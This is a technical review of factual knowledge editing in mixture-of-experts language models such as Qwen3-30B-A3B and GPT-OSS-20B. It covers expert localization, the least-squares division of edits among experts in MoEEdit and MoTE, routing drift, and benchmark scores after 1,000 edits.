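| Relation | Validation facts | Average rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Place of work | 5 | 1.39 |
| Administrative region | 6 | 1.24 |
| Country | 6 | 1.07 |
| Headquarters | 5 | 1.01 |
| Citizenship | 9 | 0.83 |
| Native language | 12 | 0.43 |
| Continent | 6 | 0.29 |
| Position in a sports team | 6 | 0.04 |
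| Genre | 7 | 0.02 |

The groups are small, but the expert clearly contributes most when the answer is a place smaller than a continent. Herbst and colleagues, who labelled the experts in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, independently reached a similar description. They labelled expert 69 of layer 44 as predicting geographical sub-regions or state abbreviations from the surrounding text. Neither paper mentions the other's result, and the two groups may have used different versions of the model, so we can only infer that they describe the same expert. If they do, expert 69 helps the model produce many kinds of place names and doesn't hold any particular fact.

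### Why this says little about where to edit

Lu and colleagues restored activations only at the prompt's final token, where the model is about to answer. Strong effects in late layers are normal at that token, as in GPT-2 XL. ROME instead edits at the subject's last token, and an edit there in layer 44 of 48 would leave very few attention layers to carry the change to the final token. The layer 44 result is therefore not evidence against editing early layers, and expert 69 would be a poor target for a normal ROME edit.

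Restoring an expert's contribution also does not show that the expert stores the fact. In the clean run, earlier layers may already have retrieved the answer and added it to the vector entering layer 44. Restoring an expert that only amplifies this answer would produce a rescue even if the expert's own weights do not store the fact.

The researchers kept each run's routing fixed. When they removed an expert's contribution to measure it, no other expert took its place, and the weights on the remaining experts did not change. In normal use, a change in one layer can alter which experts the router picks in later layers.

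### One fact, many experts

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, asked factual questions in 12 to 42 languages and kept those that the model answered correctly in some languages but not in others. For each question, they searched across layers and over every token of the question and answer for experts with reliably higher routing weights when the answer was correct. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 6,144 experts, they found about 17 per question on average, spread fairly evenly over the layers they searched. They excluded the first and last six layers, so they did not search layer 44.

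To test these experts, they switched them off and asked the question again, letting the router pick others instead. The table gives the share of previously correct answers that became wrong:

| Experts switched off | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for the question | 35.5% | 48.0% |
| Those found for a different question | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| Random experts, same number | 4.4% | 5.0% |

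The experts identified for a question clearly matter more for that question than for others. But without them, Qwen3 still gave about two thirds of its correct answers, and it lost the answer in every language for only 38 of 325 questions. Bandarkar and colleagues conclude that knowledge is redundant and widely dispersed. They add that their method finds experts important for retrieving a fact, which may not be the ones that store it.

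Most of the experts they found were unique to one question. This is partly because the method excludes the roughly 5% of experts that are heavily used for many questions. An expert with a broad role in recall, as expert 69 seems to have for places, could easily be among those excluded. The questions also cover only facts that the model knows in some languages but not in others. Switching off experts was markedly less effective for facts that the model knew in more than 80% of the languages, so well-known facts may be stored even more redundantly.

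### Do experts specialize in facts, subjects or tasks?

*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for experts that matter to a whole relation, such as countries and their capitals. It scores each hidden unit by how much the unit's contribution to the residual stream raises the log probability of the right answer. For each relation, it takes the 100 highest-scoring units and counts how many belong to each expert.

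In Qwen1.5-MoE, an older model with shared experts, expert 59 of layer 20 was among the top five for birthplaces, capitals and national languages, but not for the colours of fruit or the categories of objects, which shared two other leading experts. This suggests that experts handle groups of related facts. Like Lu's result, it describes units that push the output directly towards the answer. Nearly all the leading experts were in the upper third of the network. A unit that retrieves information early, for later layers to use, could get a low score.

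The effect of blocking these experts varied by relation. Li and colleagues measured it by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer is always the top prediction and 0.5 if it is always second. Blocking the ten leading experts for capitals lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's score on that relation from 0.71 to 0.40, while blocking the ten for birthplaces lowered its score on that relation only from 0.85 to 0.81. Blocking only the leading expert never lowered the model's score by more than 0.06 in the five relations the paper details.

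Much of a model's factual recall depends on the experts with the highest routing weights. When Li and colleagues restricted Mixtral to its top-scoring expert in each layer, the right answer was among its ten most probable tokens for 86% of prompts, compared with 90% normally. For Qwen1.5-MoE, the figure was 82% with its shared experts and the top routed expert, compared with 85% normally. It fell to 4% when the second-ranked routed expert replaced the top one.

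The model reached 3% with only its shared experts and 0% with only its top routed expert, so it needs both. Li and colleagues interpret this as a division of labour in which shared experts handle general processing and routed experts add specific knowledge, but the test does not show what each of them does.

Herbst and colleagues argue that experts specialize in narrow tasks. For each expert, they collected the passages in which it made its largest contributions to the residual stream and had a language model write a one-sentence label. In a second run, they tested whether the label could be used to distinguish new passages for that expert from passages for other experts in the same layer. Most labels scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One expert in OLMoE, an open model with 64 experts per layer, closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Another, in Qwen3, completes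 descriptions of Iranian villages and districts.

These labels describe what an expert does when it is most active, and may miss what it does the rest of the time. They can also be too narrow. One label described a Qwen3 expert as responding only to philosophical and legal propositions, but on inspection the expert responded to explanations of all kinds.

Wang and colleagues are more sceptical that experts have roles people can recognize. The router is a linear map, so tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores and mostly go to the same experts. Tokens with very different vectors can also go to the same experts. They argue that specialization reflects how the model arranges its vectors and need not follow human categories. For instance, in the later layers of GPT-OSS-20B, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly identical sets of experts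 when the model processed them as input.

The two accounts are compatible, since vectors for similar tasks may well lie close together. Neither account describes a router that looks up a subject and sends it to an expert reserved for it. Models have too few experts for that. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, activates 8 of 128 experts for each token, so an average expert processes one token in sixteen.

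### Is it justified to edit a single expert?

Tracing does not justify the claim that a single expert holds a fact. The best single expert found so far accounts for half of one layer's effect, at a token where ROME does not edit. There is not even that much evidence for Mixtral.

However, a successful edit does not require finding where the model stores the old fact, as Hase and colleagues showed for layers. An edited expert could outweigh the other active experts' contributions, as long as it is active and has a reasonably large weight.

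Routing is the greater obstacle, because the router can send the same subject to different experts in different contexts, bypassing the edited one. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B the word "apple" in everyday text and in program code. In the first layer, the router chose largely the same experts for both, but the overlap shrank in later layers. Editing a single expert should therefore be more reliable in an early layer, though a test of one word in one model is weak evidence.

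Anyone considering such an edit can first check the routing by running the subject through the model in many contexts and recording which experts the router picks at the subject's last token, and with what weights. If the router nearly always picks the same expert with a large weight, editing that expert alone is a reasonable experiment. If the set varies, the edit has to cover several experts. If the model has a shared expert, editing it avoids the problem because every mention of the subject passes through it.

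## How is one edit divided among several experts?

The least-squares solution gives each active expert a share of the edit that depends on its router weight and the length of its key. The expert with the largest router weight usually changes most, because a small change to its matrix has a large effect on the layer's output.

*MoEEdit* sets up the problem as follows. Let $W_j$ be the down-projection of expert $j$ and $k_j$ its key. The layer's output is the sum of $g_jW_jk_j$ over all $N$ experts, where the router weight $g_j$ is zero for an expert that does not run. As in ROME, a gradient search finds the value $v_*$ that the whole layer should put out at the subject's last token. The search does not determine how much of $v_*$ each expert should supply, and infinitely many divisions would work. *MoEEdit* chooses the changes $\Delta_j$ that minimize

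$$\Big\|\sum_j g_j(W_j+\Delta_j)k_j-v_*\Big\|^2+\sum_{p}\Big\|\sum_j g_{p,j}\,\Delta_j\,k_{p,j}\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_j\|\Delta_j\|^2$$

The first term is the error on the new fact. The second, the preservation term, measures how much the layer's output changes for ordinary tokens $p$. The third penalizes large changes to any expert. For a batch of edits, the first term becomes a sum over the facts.

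The router weights are constants in this problem because a layer's router chooses experts before any of them run. An edit to the down-projections therefore can't change the routing in that layer, although it can in later ones.

### One long key

The problem looks much more like ROME's if we place the experts' matrices side by side and stack their keys, each multiplied by its router weight, into one long vector:

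$$\Delta=\big[\Delta_1\;\cdots\;\Delta_N\big],\qquad \psi=\begin{pmatrix}g_1k_1\\ \vdots\\ g_Nk_N\end{pmatrix}$$

The layer can be treated as having one wide matrix and one key, as in a dense model. Multiplying the change in that matrix by the key gives $\Delta\psi=\sum_j g_j\Delta_jk_j$, the change in the layer's output.

Let $r$ be the part of the value that is still missing, $v_*-\sum_j g_jW_jk_j$. For a single fact, and without the preservation term, we have to minimize $\|\Delta\psi-r\|^2+\lambda\|\Delta\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta(\psi\psi^T+\lambda I)=r\psi^T$, and the solution is

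$$\Delta=\frac{r\,\psi^T}{\psi^T\psi+\lambda}$$

This is again a column times a row, so the edit to the whole layer has rank one. Cutting it back into blocks gives the change for each expert:

$$\Delta_j=\frac{g_j\,r\,k_j^T}{\sum_i g_i^2|k_i|^2+\lambda}$$

Every active expert receives a rank-one edit that pushes its output in the same direction, $r$. Inactive experts don't change. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its router weight $g_j$ once more, so expert $j$, with key $k_j$, supplies a share of the new output proportional to $g_j^2|k_j|^2$. An expert with twice the router weight of another therefore supplies four times as much if their keys are equally long.

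### An edit shared by two experts

Suppose the router picks expert A with weight 0.7 and expert B with weight 0.3, both keys have length 1, and $\lambda$ is 0. The denominator is $0.49+0.09=0.58$, so A supplies $0.49/0.58$, or about 84%, of the change in output, and B supplies about 16%.

We could also edit only one of them. This table gives the size of each change to the weights, as a multiple of the length of $r$:

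| Experts edited | Change to A | Change to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.21 | 0.52 | 1.31 |
| A only | 1.43 | 0 | 1.43 |
| B only | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

All three edits produce exactly $v_*$ on the edit's own prompt, but they affect other prompts differently. Suppose another token gives B a weight of 0.7, and its key in B overlaps with the edited key by a tenth. The joint edit shifts that token's output by about 4% of $r$ through B, while the edit to B alone shifts it by 23%. The edit to B alone can also overshoot. If a paraphrase raises B's weight from 0.3 to 0.6, the output moves by twice the intended amount.

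The joint edit can also weaken when a paraphrase changes which experts are chosen. If an unedited expert C replaces A, and B keeps its weight, only B's 16% of the change remains. If C replaces B instead, A still supplies its 84%. Routing does depend on context. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) compares pairs of sentences that share a word, and reports that the router chose fewer of the same experts when the word had a different sense in each. A good paraphrase keeps the sense of the subject, so it should usually change the routing less than a change of sense does.

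Models with more active experts depend less on any one of them. If eight experts had equal weights and equally long keys, each would supply one eighth of the change, and replacing one would leave 87.5% of the edit in place. Editing only one of the eight would require changing that expert eight times as much as the joint edit does.

Averaging over random openings, as ROME does, could protect an edit against changes in routing. Suppose the router picks A and B after half of the openings and C and B after the other half, always giving B a weight of 0.3 and the other expert 0.7. The average long key then includes all three experts, with router weights of 0.35 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.35 for C. An edit built on this average delivers the full change after every opening, with 73% coming from A or C and 27% from B. However, the total change to the model's weights is larger, at 1.73 times the length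 of $r$ instead of 1.31. The program has to average the weighted keys $g_jk_j$, counting an inactive expert as zero. Averaging the router weights and keys separately would give a different vector, for the same reason as in a gated block.

*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solves a similar problem in models that look up learned vectors for short sequences of tokens and add the result to the normal computation. Rewording a fact can trigger different vectors, much as it can trigger different experts. *EngramEdit* therefore generates several wordings of each fact and solves one least-squares problem to update all the vectors they use. It also penalizes changes more strongly for vectors that many inputs share. *MoEEdit*, by contrast, uses the same $\lambda$ for every expert, regardless of how often the router selects that expert.

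A shared expert would also fit the formula, with a weight that doesn't depend on the router. With a weight of 1 and a key of length 1, it would supply 63% of the change in this example, leaving 31% for A and 6% for B. Most of the edit would then remain however the routing changed. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert, but the formulas that Maksimov and colleagues use for this model cover only the routed experts.

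With a positive $\lambda$, the layer no longer produces $v_*$ exactly, because its output changes by $r$ multiplied by $s/(s+\lambda)$, where $s$ is the squared length of the long key. In the example $s$ is 0.58, so $\lambda=1$ would make only 37% of the intended change. *MoEEdit* uses $\lambda=1$, but real keys needn't have length 1, and longer keys reduce the shortfall. Spreading the weight over more experts shortens the long key, so the same $\lambda$ weakens an edit more in a layer with eight active experts than in one with two.

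### The cost of protecting ordinary text

With the preservation term, the exact solution needs a key covariance for the long keys. If $C_\psi$ is the average of $\psi\psi^T$ over ordinary tokens, the counterpart of ROME's formula is

$$\Delta=\frac{r\,(C_\psi^{-1}\psi)^T}{\psi^TC_\psi^{-1}\psi}$$

$C_\psi$ is a square matrix with $N\times d_k$ rows, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in one expert's key. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts, the matrix has $128\times768=98{,}304$ rows and 9.7 billion entries. In 32-bit precision it takes 38.7 GB for one layer, 36 times as much as the covariance for GPT-J. GPT-OSS-20B has fewer but wider experts, with 2,880 key entries each according to *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), and its matrix takes 34.0 GB.

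*MoEEdit* gives a much higher memory requirement because it counts a separate system of this size for each entry of the residual stream. For Qwen3, whose stream has 2,048 entries, that would come to about 79 TB. However, the paper's derivation shows that all these systems share one matrix, which a program would have to store and factorize only once. The 38.7 GB would fit on a large graphics card, but it would be hard to fit alongside a 30-billion-parameter model, which itself takes about 60 GB in 16-bit precision.

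*MoEEdit* avoids the large matrix by protecting each expert separately. It collects a covariance for each expert's keys and, like AlphaEdit, confines the expert's update to directions in which those keys have almost no component. For Qwen3, the 128 small covariances take up 302 MB in total. Let $P_j$ be the projection onto the permitted directions for expert $j$. The projected key $P_jk_j$ replaces $k_j$ in the formula for $\Delta_j$, and the preservation term drops out.

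This protection is stricter than the original objective. The preservation term only requires the layer's total output to stay the same on ordinary text, so a change in one expert could cancel a change in another. The exact solution might even alter experts that aren't used for the fact, to cancel side effects. The projection requires each expert's own output to stay the same, which rules out such cancellation and leaves less room for the edit.

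Projecting the keys also changes how the experts divide the edit, because only the permitted part of each key counts. Suppose the router weights are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and the squared length of the projected key is 0.1 for A and 0.8 for B. A's share is proportional to $0.7^2\times0.1=0.049$ and B's to $0.3^2\times0.8=0.072$, so B supplies about 60% of the change despite its smaller router weight.

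*MoEEdit* uses 100,000 samples to estimate the covariances. If each sample is a single token, an average Qwen3 expert receives about 6,250 of them, or eight per entry of its key. That is slightly below the ten per entry that worked reliably on Llama-2. A rarely used expert receives fewer, so the method could mistake directions missing from its sample for unused ones.

A closer analogue of ROME would keep the separate covariances but use them as a penalty. Let $C_j$ be the average of $g_j^2k_jk_j^T$ over ordinary tokens. If we penalize the change in each expert's weighted output and require the layer to produce $v_*$ exactly, the solution is

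$$\Delta_j=\frac{g_j\,r\,(C_j^{-1}k_j)^T}{\sum_i g_i^2\,k_i^TC_i^{-1}k_i}$$

This needs only matrices of side 768, and the layer still outputs $v_*$ exactly. Neither *MoEEdit* nor Maksimov and colleagues test it.

### Solving for one expert at a time

Even with the preservation term gone, *MoEEdit* treats a batch of edits as too expensive to solve at once, since the equations still have side $N\times d_k$. It uses block coordinate descent, which means improving one block of unknowns while holding the others fixed. Each expert is a block:

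1. Put the experts that at least one fact in the batch uses in random order.
2. For the next expert, calculate what is still missing from each fact's value, given the current changes to all the other experts.
3. Solve a least-squares problem for this expert alone. Its matrix has side $d_k$, which is 768 for Qwen3.
4. Move on to the next expert, and repeat the whole round several times.
5. Apply each expert's projection to its final update and add the result to its weights.

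In step 3, with $r_i$ now standing for what is missing from fact $i$'s value when expert $j$ has no update, the update before projection is

$$\hat\Delta_j=\Big(\sum_i g_{i,j}\,r_i\,\tilde k_{i,j}^T\Big)\Big(\sum_i g_{i,j}^2\,\tilde k_{i,j}\tilde k_{i,j}^T+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

Here $\tilde k_{i,j}$ is the projected key. Code that follows the paper's printed definition of $r_i$ would make the layer overshoot by $g_jW_jk_j$, the unedited output of expert $j$, because the definition subtracts only the other experts' outputs from $v_*$. This is presumably an error in the text, because the published edits work.

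The two-expert example shows what the repeated rounds achieve. With $\lambda=0$, whichever expert comes first supplies the entire change, and nothing is left for the other. If B comes first, we get the expensive edit to B alone. A positive $\lambda$ makes the best division unique, and the rounds gradually approach it. These are the changes for $\lambda=0.1$ if B happens to come first in every round, again as multiples of the length of $r$:

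| Rounds completed | Change to A | Change to B | Part of $r$ delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.58 | 91% |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 88% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 86% |
| Exact solution | 1.03 | 0.44 | 85% |

After one round, the layer's output is already close to its final value, but the change to B is more than three times as large as it should be. Later rounds mainly move the edit to A, where it incurs a smaller penalty. A program that checked only the error on the new fact would therefore stop too early.

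*MoEEdit* uses four rounds for Qwen3-30B-A3B and ten for GPT-OSS-20B. Four may be too few when $\lambda$ is small compared with the keys' squared lengths, because the division among experts then converges slowly. With enough rounds, the method reaches the exact minimum of its objective. That minimum falls a little short of $v_*$ because of $\lambda$, so the edit is a least-squares fit like MEMIT's rather than an exact insertion like ROME's.

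### Inverting a matrix the size of the batch

Maksimov and colleagues found a shortcut that solves for all the experts together. Let the columns of $\Psi$ be the long keys of the $T$ facts in a batch, and let the columns of $R$ be the missing parts of their values. The solution for the batch is

$$\Delta=R\,\Psi^T(\Psi\Psi^T+\lambda I)^{-1}=R\,(\Psi^T\Psi+\lambda I)^{-1}\Psi^T$$

The two forms are equal by the Woodbury identity. This follows from $\Psi^T(\Psi\Psi^T+\lambda I) = (\Psi^T\Psi+\lambda I)\Psi^T$ by moving each bracket to the other side as an inverse. The matrix inverted in the left-hand form has 98,304 rows for Qwen3. The one in the right-hand form has $T$ rows, and $T$ is 50 in the experiments, so it has 2,500 entries instead of 9.7 billion. For a single fact, it is the number $\psi^T\psi+\lambda$, and the formula becomes the rank-one solution above.

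Each entry of the small matrix measures how much two facts overlap. It is the sum of the products of their keys in every expert that both facts use, with each product weighted by both facts' router weights. Two facts with no expert in common have zero overlap, so their edits do not affect each other.

The Woodbury reduction is exact. *MoEEdit* made its edits in batches of 50, so it could have used this reduction to find the minimum of its own objective without any rounds. With $\lambda=0$, the layer would produce every new value exactly, provided that no fact's projected long key is a linear combination of the others. Such combinations should be rare among 50 vectors with 98,304 entries each.

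The shortcut depends on removing the preservation term first. If the full covariance $C_\psi$ replaced $\lambda I$, the program would have to invert that huge matrix before reducing anything. Separate covariances for each expert would avoid this problem because their inverses are small.

### The Tucker restriction

Maksimov and colleagues first tried to build a complete editor by combining this solution with an update spread over several layers, as in MEMIT, but the edits were disappointing. They concluded that, with this formula, the experts were updated as unrelated blocks, although experts in the same layer are trained together and should have much in common. Their final method, MoTE, allows only updates that fit a pattern shared by the experts.

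They find this pattern with a Tucker decomposition, which extends to three dimensions the idea of keeping only a matrix's largest components. The method works in five steps:

1. Stack all the down-projections of a layer into a block of numbers. For Qwen3 this block measures 128 experts by 2,048 outputs by 768 key entries.
2. Find the leading directions along each of the three dimensions, after rescaling the weights by the covariance of the keys. These directions stay fixed from then on.
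3. Compress each fact's projected keys and its missing value to their components along these directions.
4. Solve the least-squares problem for a small core of numbers, again by inverting a matrix with $T$ rows.
5. Expand the core into an update for every expert, and apply each expert's projection.

The update for expert $j$ has the form

$$\Delta_j=U_{out}\Big(\sum_a u_{ja}\,G_a\Big)U_{in}^T\,P_j$$

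The matrices $G_a$ make up the core, and $u_{ja}$ sets how much of $G_a$ goes to expert $j$. $U_{in}$ contains the permitted key directions and $U_{out}$ the permitted output directions.

This restriction no longer guarantees exact insertion, even when $\lambda$ is 0, because the layer can change only along the directions in $U_{out}$. If the missing value is $(3, 4)$ and only the first direction is available, the layer receives $(3, 0)$. The edit will still work if the discarded part matters little for the new answer, but the least-squares error doesn't show whether it does, because it covers only the permitted directions.

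The restriction can also alter experts that the router doesn't select for the fact. Suppose a layer has two experts, A and B, and the decomposition keeps a single expert direction with entries 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. The router sends a fact to A alone, with a weight of 1 and a compressed key of length 1. To change A by the full $r$, the method has to change B by 1.33 times as much, although B never runs for this fact. The change to B might help with a paraphrase that the router sends to B, but only if B's key for the subject resembles A's.

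There is little reason to expect such a resemblance. All experts write to the same residual stream, so it makes sense for them to share output directions, but their keys have no common coordinates. Reordering an expert's hidden units, along with the matching rows and columns of its three matrices, would change the key directions that the Tucker decomposition finds without changing what the expert computes. Shared key directions are easier to justify in a model like Mixtral, whose experts probably began as copies of one MLP.

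### Copying the edit to earlier layers

MoTE solves for the core only at the last edited layer, then reuses it in the earlier ones. For Qwen3-30B-A3B it edits layers 3 to 7. Layer 7 receives the full core, layer 6 half of it, layer 5 a third, layer 4 a quarter and layer 3 a fifth. Each layer expands its portion with its own Tucker directions.

Maksimov and colleagues describe this as MEMIT's schedule, but it omits the essential step of remeasuring the gap before each layer. With that step, MEMIT's portions (a fifth of the whole gap, then a quarter of the remainder, and so on) add up to exactly the whole gap. MoTE takes every fraction from the original gap, so its portions add up to 2.28 times the gap. If every layer delivered its portion in full, the edit would overshoot by more than the size of the intended change.

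The earlier layers probably deliver much less than that. The core matches the subject's keys and experts in layer 7, but these are different in layer 3. The Tucker directions also do not correspond across layers, because the decomposition orders them by size and their signs are arbitrary. Most of the intended change may come from the last layer alone. Editing only that layer would show whether the copies contribute anything, but the paper does not include this test.

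Copying may also explain why the first attempt did badly. It reused the last layer's long keys in the earlier layers, where expert 69, for example, is a completely different network. Maksimov and colleagues found that on all three of their models, the expert-by-expert solver's edits succeeded more often when it solved each layer with that layer's own keys than when it copied the last solution. The Tucker form did make copied edits more successful, but an exact Woodbury solution for each layer in turn, with the gap remeasured as in MEMIT, would need neither the copying nor the shared directions.

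## How well do edits work on mixture-of-experts models, and do they disturb routing?

Edits to mixture-of-experts models can work about as well as edits to dense models, judged by CounterFact's lenient scoring. After 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B with the method from *MoEEdit*, the model preferred the new answer on 99.3% of the edited prompts, and routers in later layers still picked an average of about 7.5 of the same 8 experts for each token. Results on other models are weaker. The published tests all involve hundreds of edits or more, so nobody seems to know how well a single ROME-style edit would work.

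### How an edit reaches later routers

Editing the experts' down-projections doesn't change routing in that layer, but it does change what the layer adds to the residual stream. After the next layer's attention and normalization, the next router therefore receives a slightly different input. An edit in layer 7 could in principle affect whether the model runs the place-name expert that Lu and colleagues traced in layer 44. *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026), which is about compressing these models, describes the most common result of altering experts in earlier layers as later routers selecting some different experts but keeping others.

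Let $\delta x$ be the change in a later router's input. The router multiplies its input by the matrix $P$, so the experts' scores change by $\delta s = P\,\delta x$. For small changes, *MoEEdit* approximates the change in the router weights as

$$\delta g \approx \big(\mathrm{diag}(g)-g\,g^{T}\big)\,P\,\delta x$$

For a single expert $e$, this is

$$\delta g_e \approx g_e\Big(\delta s_e-\sum_j g_j\,\delta s_j\Big)$$

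An expert gains weight if its score rises by more than the weighted average rise across all experts. If every score rises equally, the weights don't change. Parts of $\delta x$ perpendicular to all the rows of $P$ have no effect either. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, $P$ has 128 rows and $x$ has 2,048 entries, so for any one router, changes to $x$ along at least 1,920 independent directions don't affect the scores.

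The formula treats all experts as active, but a real router runs only the few with the highest scores, so an expert's weight can jump when the selection changes. Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0.9 and −1, and the layer runs two of them. An edit lowers the second score by 0.1 and raises the third by 0.1. According to the formula, the weights of these two experts each change by only about 0.02. But the third expert now scores higher than the second and is selected in its place, so its actual weight goes from 0 to 0.27.

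To measure such jumps, *MoEEdit* compares the sets of experts that a router picks for the same token before and after editing:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{experts chosen both times}}{\text{experts chosen at least once}}$$

In the example the overlap is only one third, although the first expert, with 73% of the weight, is still active. When a layer runs eight experts and one of them changes, the overlap is 7/9, or 78%. Two random sets of eight from 128 would have an overlap of about 3%. The measure ignores the weights, so losing the least important expert lowers it as much as losing the most important one.

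### Keeping the router's input steady

*MoEEdit* limits routing changes by using a separate projection $P_j$ for each expert $j$ (a different matrix from the router's $P$). It restricts the expert's update to directions in which ordinary keys have very small components, defined as those with eigenvalues below 0.02 in the expert's key covariance.

For an ordinary key $k$, $P_jk$ is close to zero, so the update $\hat\Delta_jP_j$ adds almost nothing to the expert's output. If that holds for every edited expert, the layer's output stays the same whatever weights the router gives them. The next router then receives the same input and picks the same experts.

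The projection can't keep the stream unchanged at the subject of an edited fact, because the edit works by changing it there.

*MoEEdit* tested routing on Qwen3-30B-A3B after 1,000 CounterFact edits, made in 20 batches of 50 and spread over layers 3 to 7. It compared the method with four that rely on gradient descent:

- plain fine-tuning
- FT-L, which is fine-tuning with a limit on the size of the change
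- AdaLoRA, which trains low-rank additions to the weights
- UnKE, which first searches for a target output and then trains the weights to produce it

In this test, all four changed only layer 7. The table gives the percentage overlap for layers 11 to 40. The last column converts the average overlap on untouched prompts into a rough number of experts.

| Method | Edited prompts | Untouched prompts | Experts kept, out of 8 |
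|---|---|---|---|
| *MoEEdit* | 87–90 | 87–90 | 7.5 |
| The same without projection | 73–74 | 73–74 | 6.8 |
| FT-L | 47–54 | 49–53 | 5.4 |
| UnKE | 44–52 | 42–50 | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 24–30 | 25–31 | 3.5 |
| AdaLoRA | 17–27 | 16–27 | 2.9 |

The projection adds about 15 points. It also lowers the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the old and new router weights from 0.083 to 0.02. Even without the projection, the method keeps far more of the original routing than fine-tuning does, so most of its advantage over fine-tuning must come from something else, possibly the least-squares solution itself, which makes a small change fitted to the subject's keys.

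*MoEEdit* warns that routing changes could cascade from layer to layer, but they don't seem to grow in its own results. Routing overlap rises slightly with depth for most of the methods, and it stays at 73% to 74% without the projection.

Edited and untouched prompts have almost the same overlap, which is odd because an edit has to change the residual stream on its own prompt. Averaging may hide the difference. If the overlap is averaged over all the tokens of a prompt, routing at the subject's last token could change a good deal without affecting the average much.

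Maksimov and colleagues measured overlap on two more models and for their own method, MoTE, the Tucker-restricted editor. These are averages over three ranges of layers, on untouched prompts:

| Model | *MoEEdit* | MoTE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.2 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 79.7 | 73.5 |

They suspect the Tucker decomposition, which forces every update through a small set of shared directions. However, MoTE also penalizes large updates less on both Qwen models, with a $\lambda$ of 0.1 and 0.01 instead of 1, and larger updates would leak more through an imperfect projection. Running both methods with the same $\lambda$ would help separate the two causes.

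### Does changed routing do harm?

A changed route is harmful only if the new experts produce a worse output. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, examined this in merged models, which combine the weights of several specialized models. Merging changes far more weights than a fact edit does, including the routers' own, and it changed 27% to 54% of the expert sets they recorded. In 78% to 97% of these cases, the change in the router's input was enough to alter the selection, and the change in its weights was not. A fact edit leaves the routers' weights as they were, so only a change in their input can alter the selection.

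Wang and colleagues then gave a merged layer the same input twice, once with the original experts and once with the new ones. The two outputs pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity between 0.90 and 0.98. Even the most similar pair of removed and added experts had an average similarity below 0.10, so most of the agreement probably comes from the experts that stayed and from the way their outputs add up.

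The size of a routing change barely predicted whether restoring the old route would improve next-token prediction. Restoring the old routes also did not reliably improve results on science questions. To check that their test could detect harm, the researchers shuffled the router's scores in four layers of OLMoE. Restoring the clean routes then raised accuracy by 12.5 to 14.8 percentage points. Routing errors can therefore do serious damage, but low overlap between the old and new routes does not by itself show that damage has occurred.

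In the editing results, too, methods with lower overlap sometimes had better specificity. On GPT-OSS-20B, UnKE had a slightly lower overlap than FT-L (57% against 61%), but its specificity on CounterFact was 14 points higher. MoTE's overlap was 6 points lower than *MoEEdit*'s, but its specificity was slightly better.

The projection is clearly valuable, but perhaps for a different reason. When Maksimov and colleagues removed it from MoTE, efficacy, generalization and specificity were all about 50% on all three models. A ruined model guessing between the old and new answers would score the same. Their objective has no separate term for preserving ordinary outputs, so only the projection protects them, whichever experts produce them.

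One could test whether routing changes reduce specificity by running the edited model with every later layer forced to use the experts it used before the edit. If specificity recovered, routing changes would be responsible for its loss. Neither editing paper includes this test.

### Scores after 1,000 edits

Efficacy in these tests isn't directly comparable to the efficacy of a single ROME edit on a fresh copy of the model, because the 50 facts in a batch are solved for together and each batch can disturb facts written by earlier batches. This table gives efficacy, generalization and specificity, in that order and in percent, after 1,000 edits in batches of 50. "Rerun" means that Maksimov and colleagues ran the method from *MoEEdit* themselves.

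| Model | Method | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Unedited | 13.3 / 15.1 / 84.5 | 41.3 / 40.5 / 40.9 |
| | *MoEEdit* | 99.3 / 94.1 / 81.0 | 84.5 / 78.0 / 42.8 |
| | *MoEEdit*, rerun | 97.9 / 86.5 / 83.5 | 75.3 / 67.3 / 43.2 |
| | MoTE | 97.0 / 82.6 / 79.6 | 72.6 / 63.9 / 42.7 |
| | Fine-tuning | 80.7 / 64.0 / 41.4 | 6.4 / 6.1 / 2.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Unedited | 11.8 / 14.7 / 84.5 | 33.2 / 32.1 / 28.0 |
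| | *MoEEdit* | 95.9 / 44.1 / 81.1 | 81.7 / 68.4 / 32.6 |
| | *MoEEdit*, rerun | 96.9 / 38.8 / 80.9 | 68.4 / 59.2 / 33.2 |
| | MoTE | 94.6 / 37.6 / 81.9 | 66.4 / 60.0 / 37.1 |
| | Fine-tuning | 83.4 / 58.4 / 55.7 | 25.6 / 23.4 / 17.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Unedited | 15.1 / 16.4 / 85.9 | 44.3 / 43.6 / 42.9 |
| | *MoEEdit*, rerun | 93.4 / 78.6 / 78.0 | 61.4 / 54.9 / 40.9 |
| | MoTE | 89.2 / 68.4 / 75.3 | 58.4 / 51.8 / 39.0 |
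| | Fine-tuning | 84.8 / 66.3 / 44.9 | 8.2 / 7.4 / 3.8 |

On the first two models, the method from *MoEEdit* lowers CounterFact specificity by only one to four points, about as much as a single ROME edit does on GPT-J. Efficacy on CounterFact is high throughout. These scores, like those for dense models, would probably be lower if the model had to write the answer itself.

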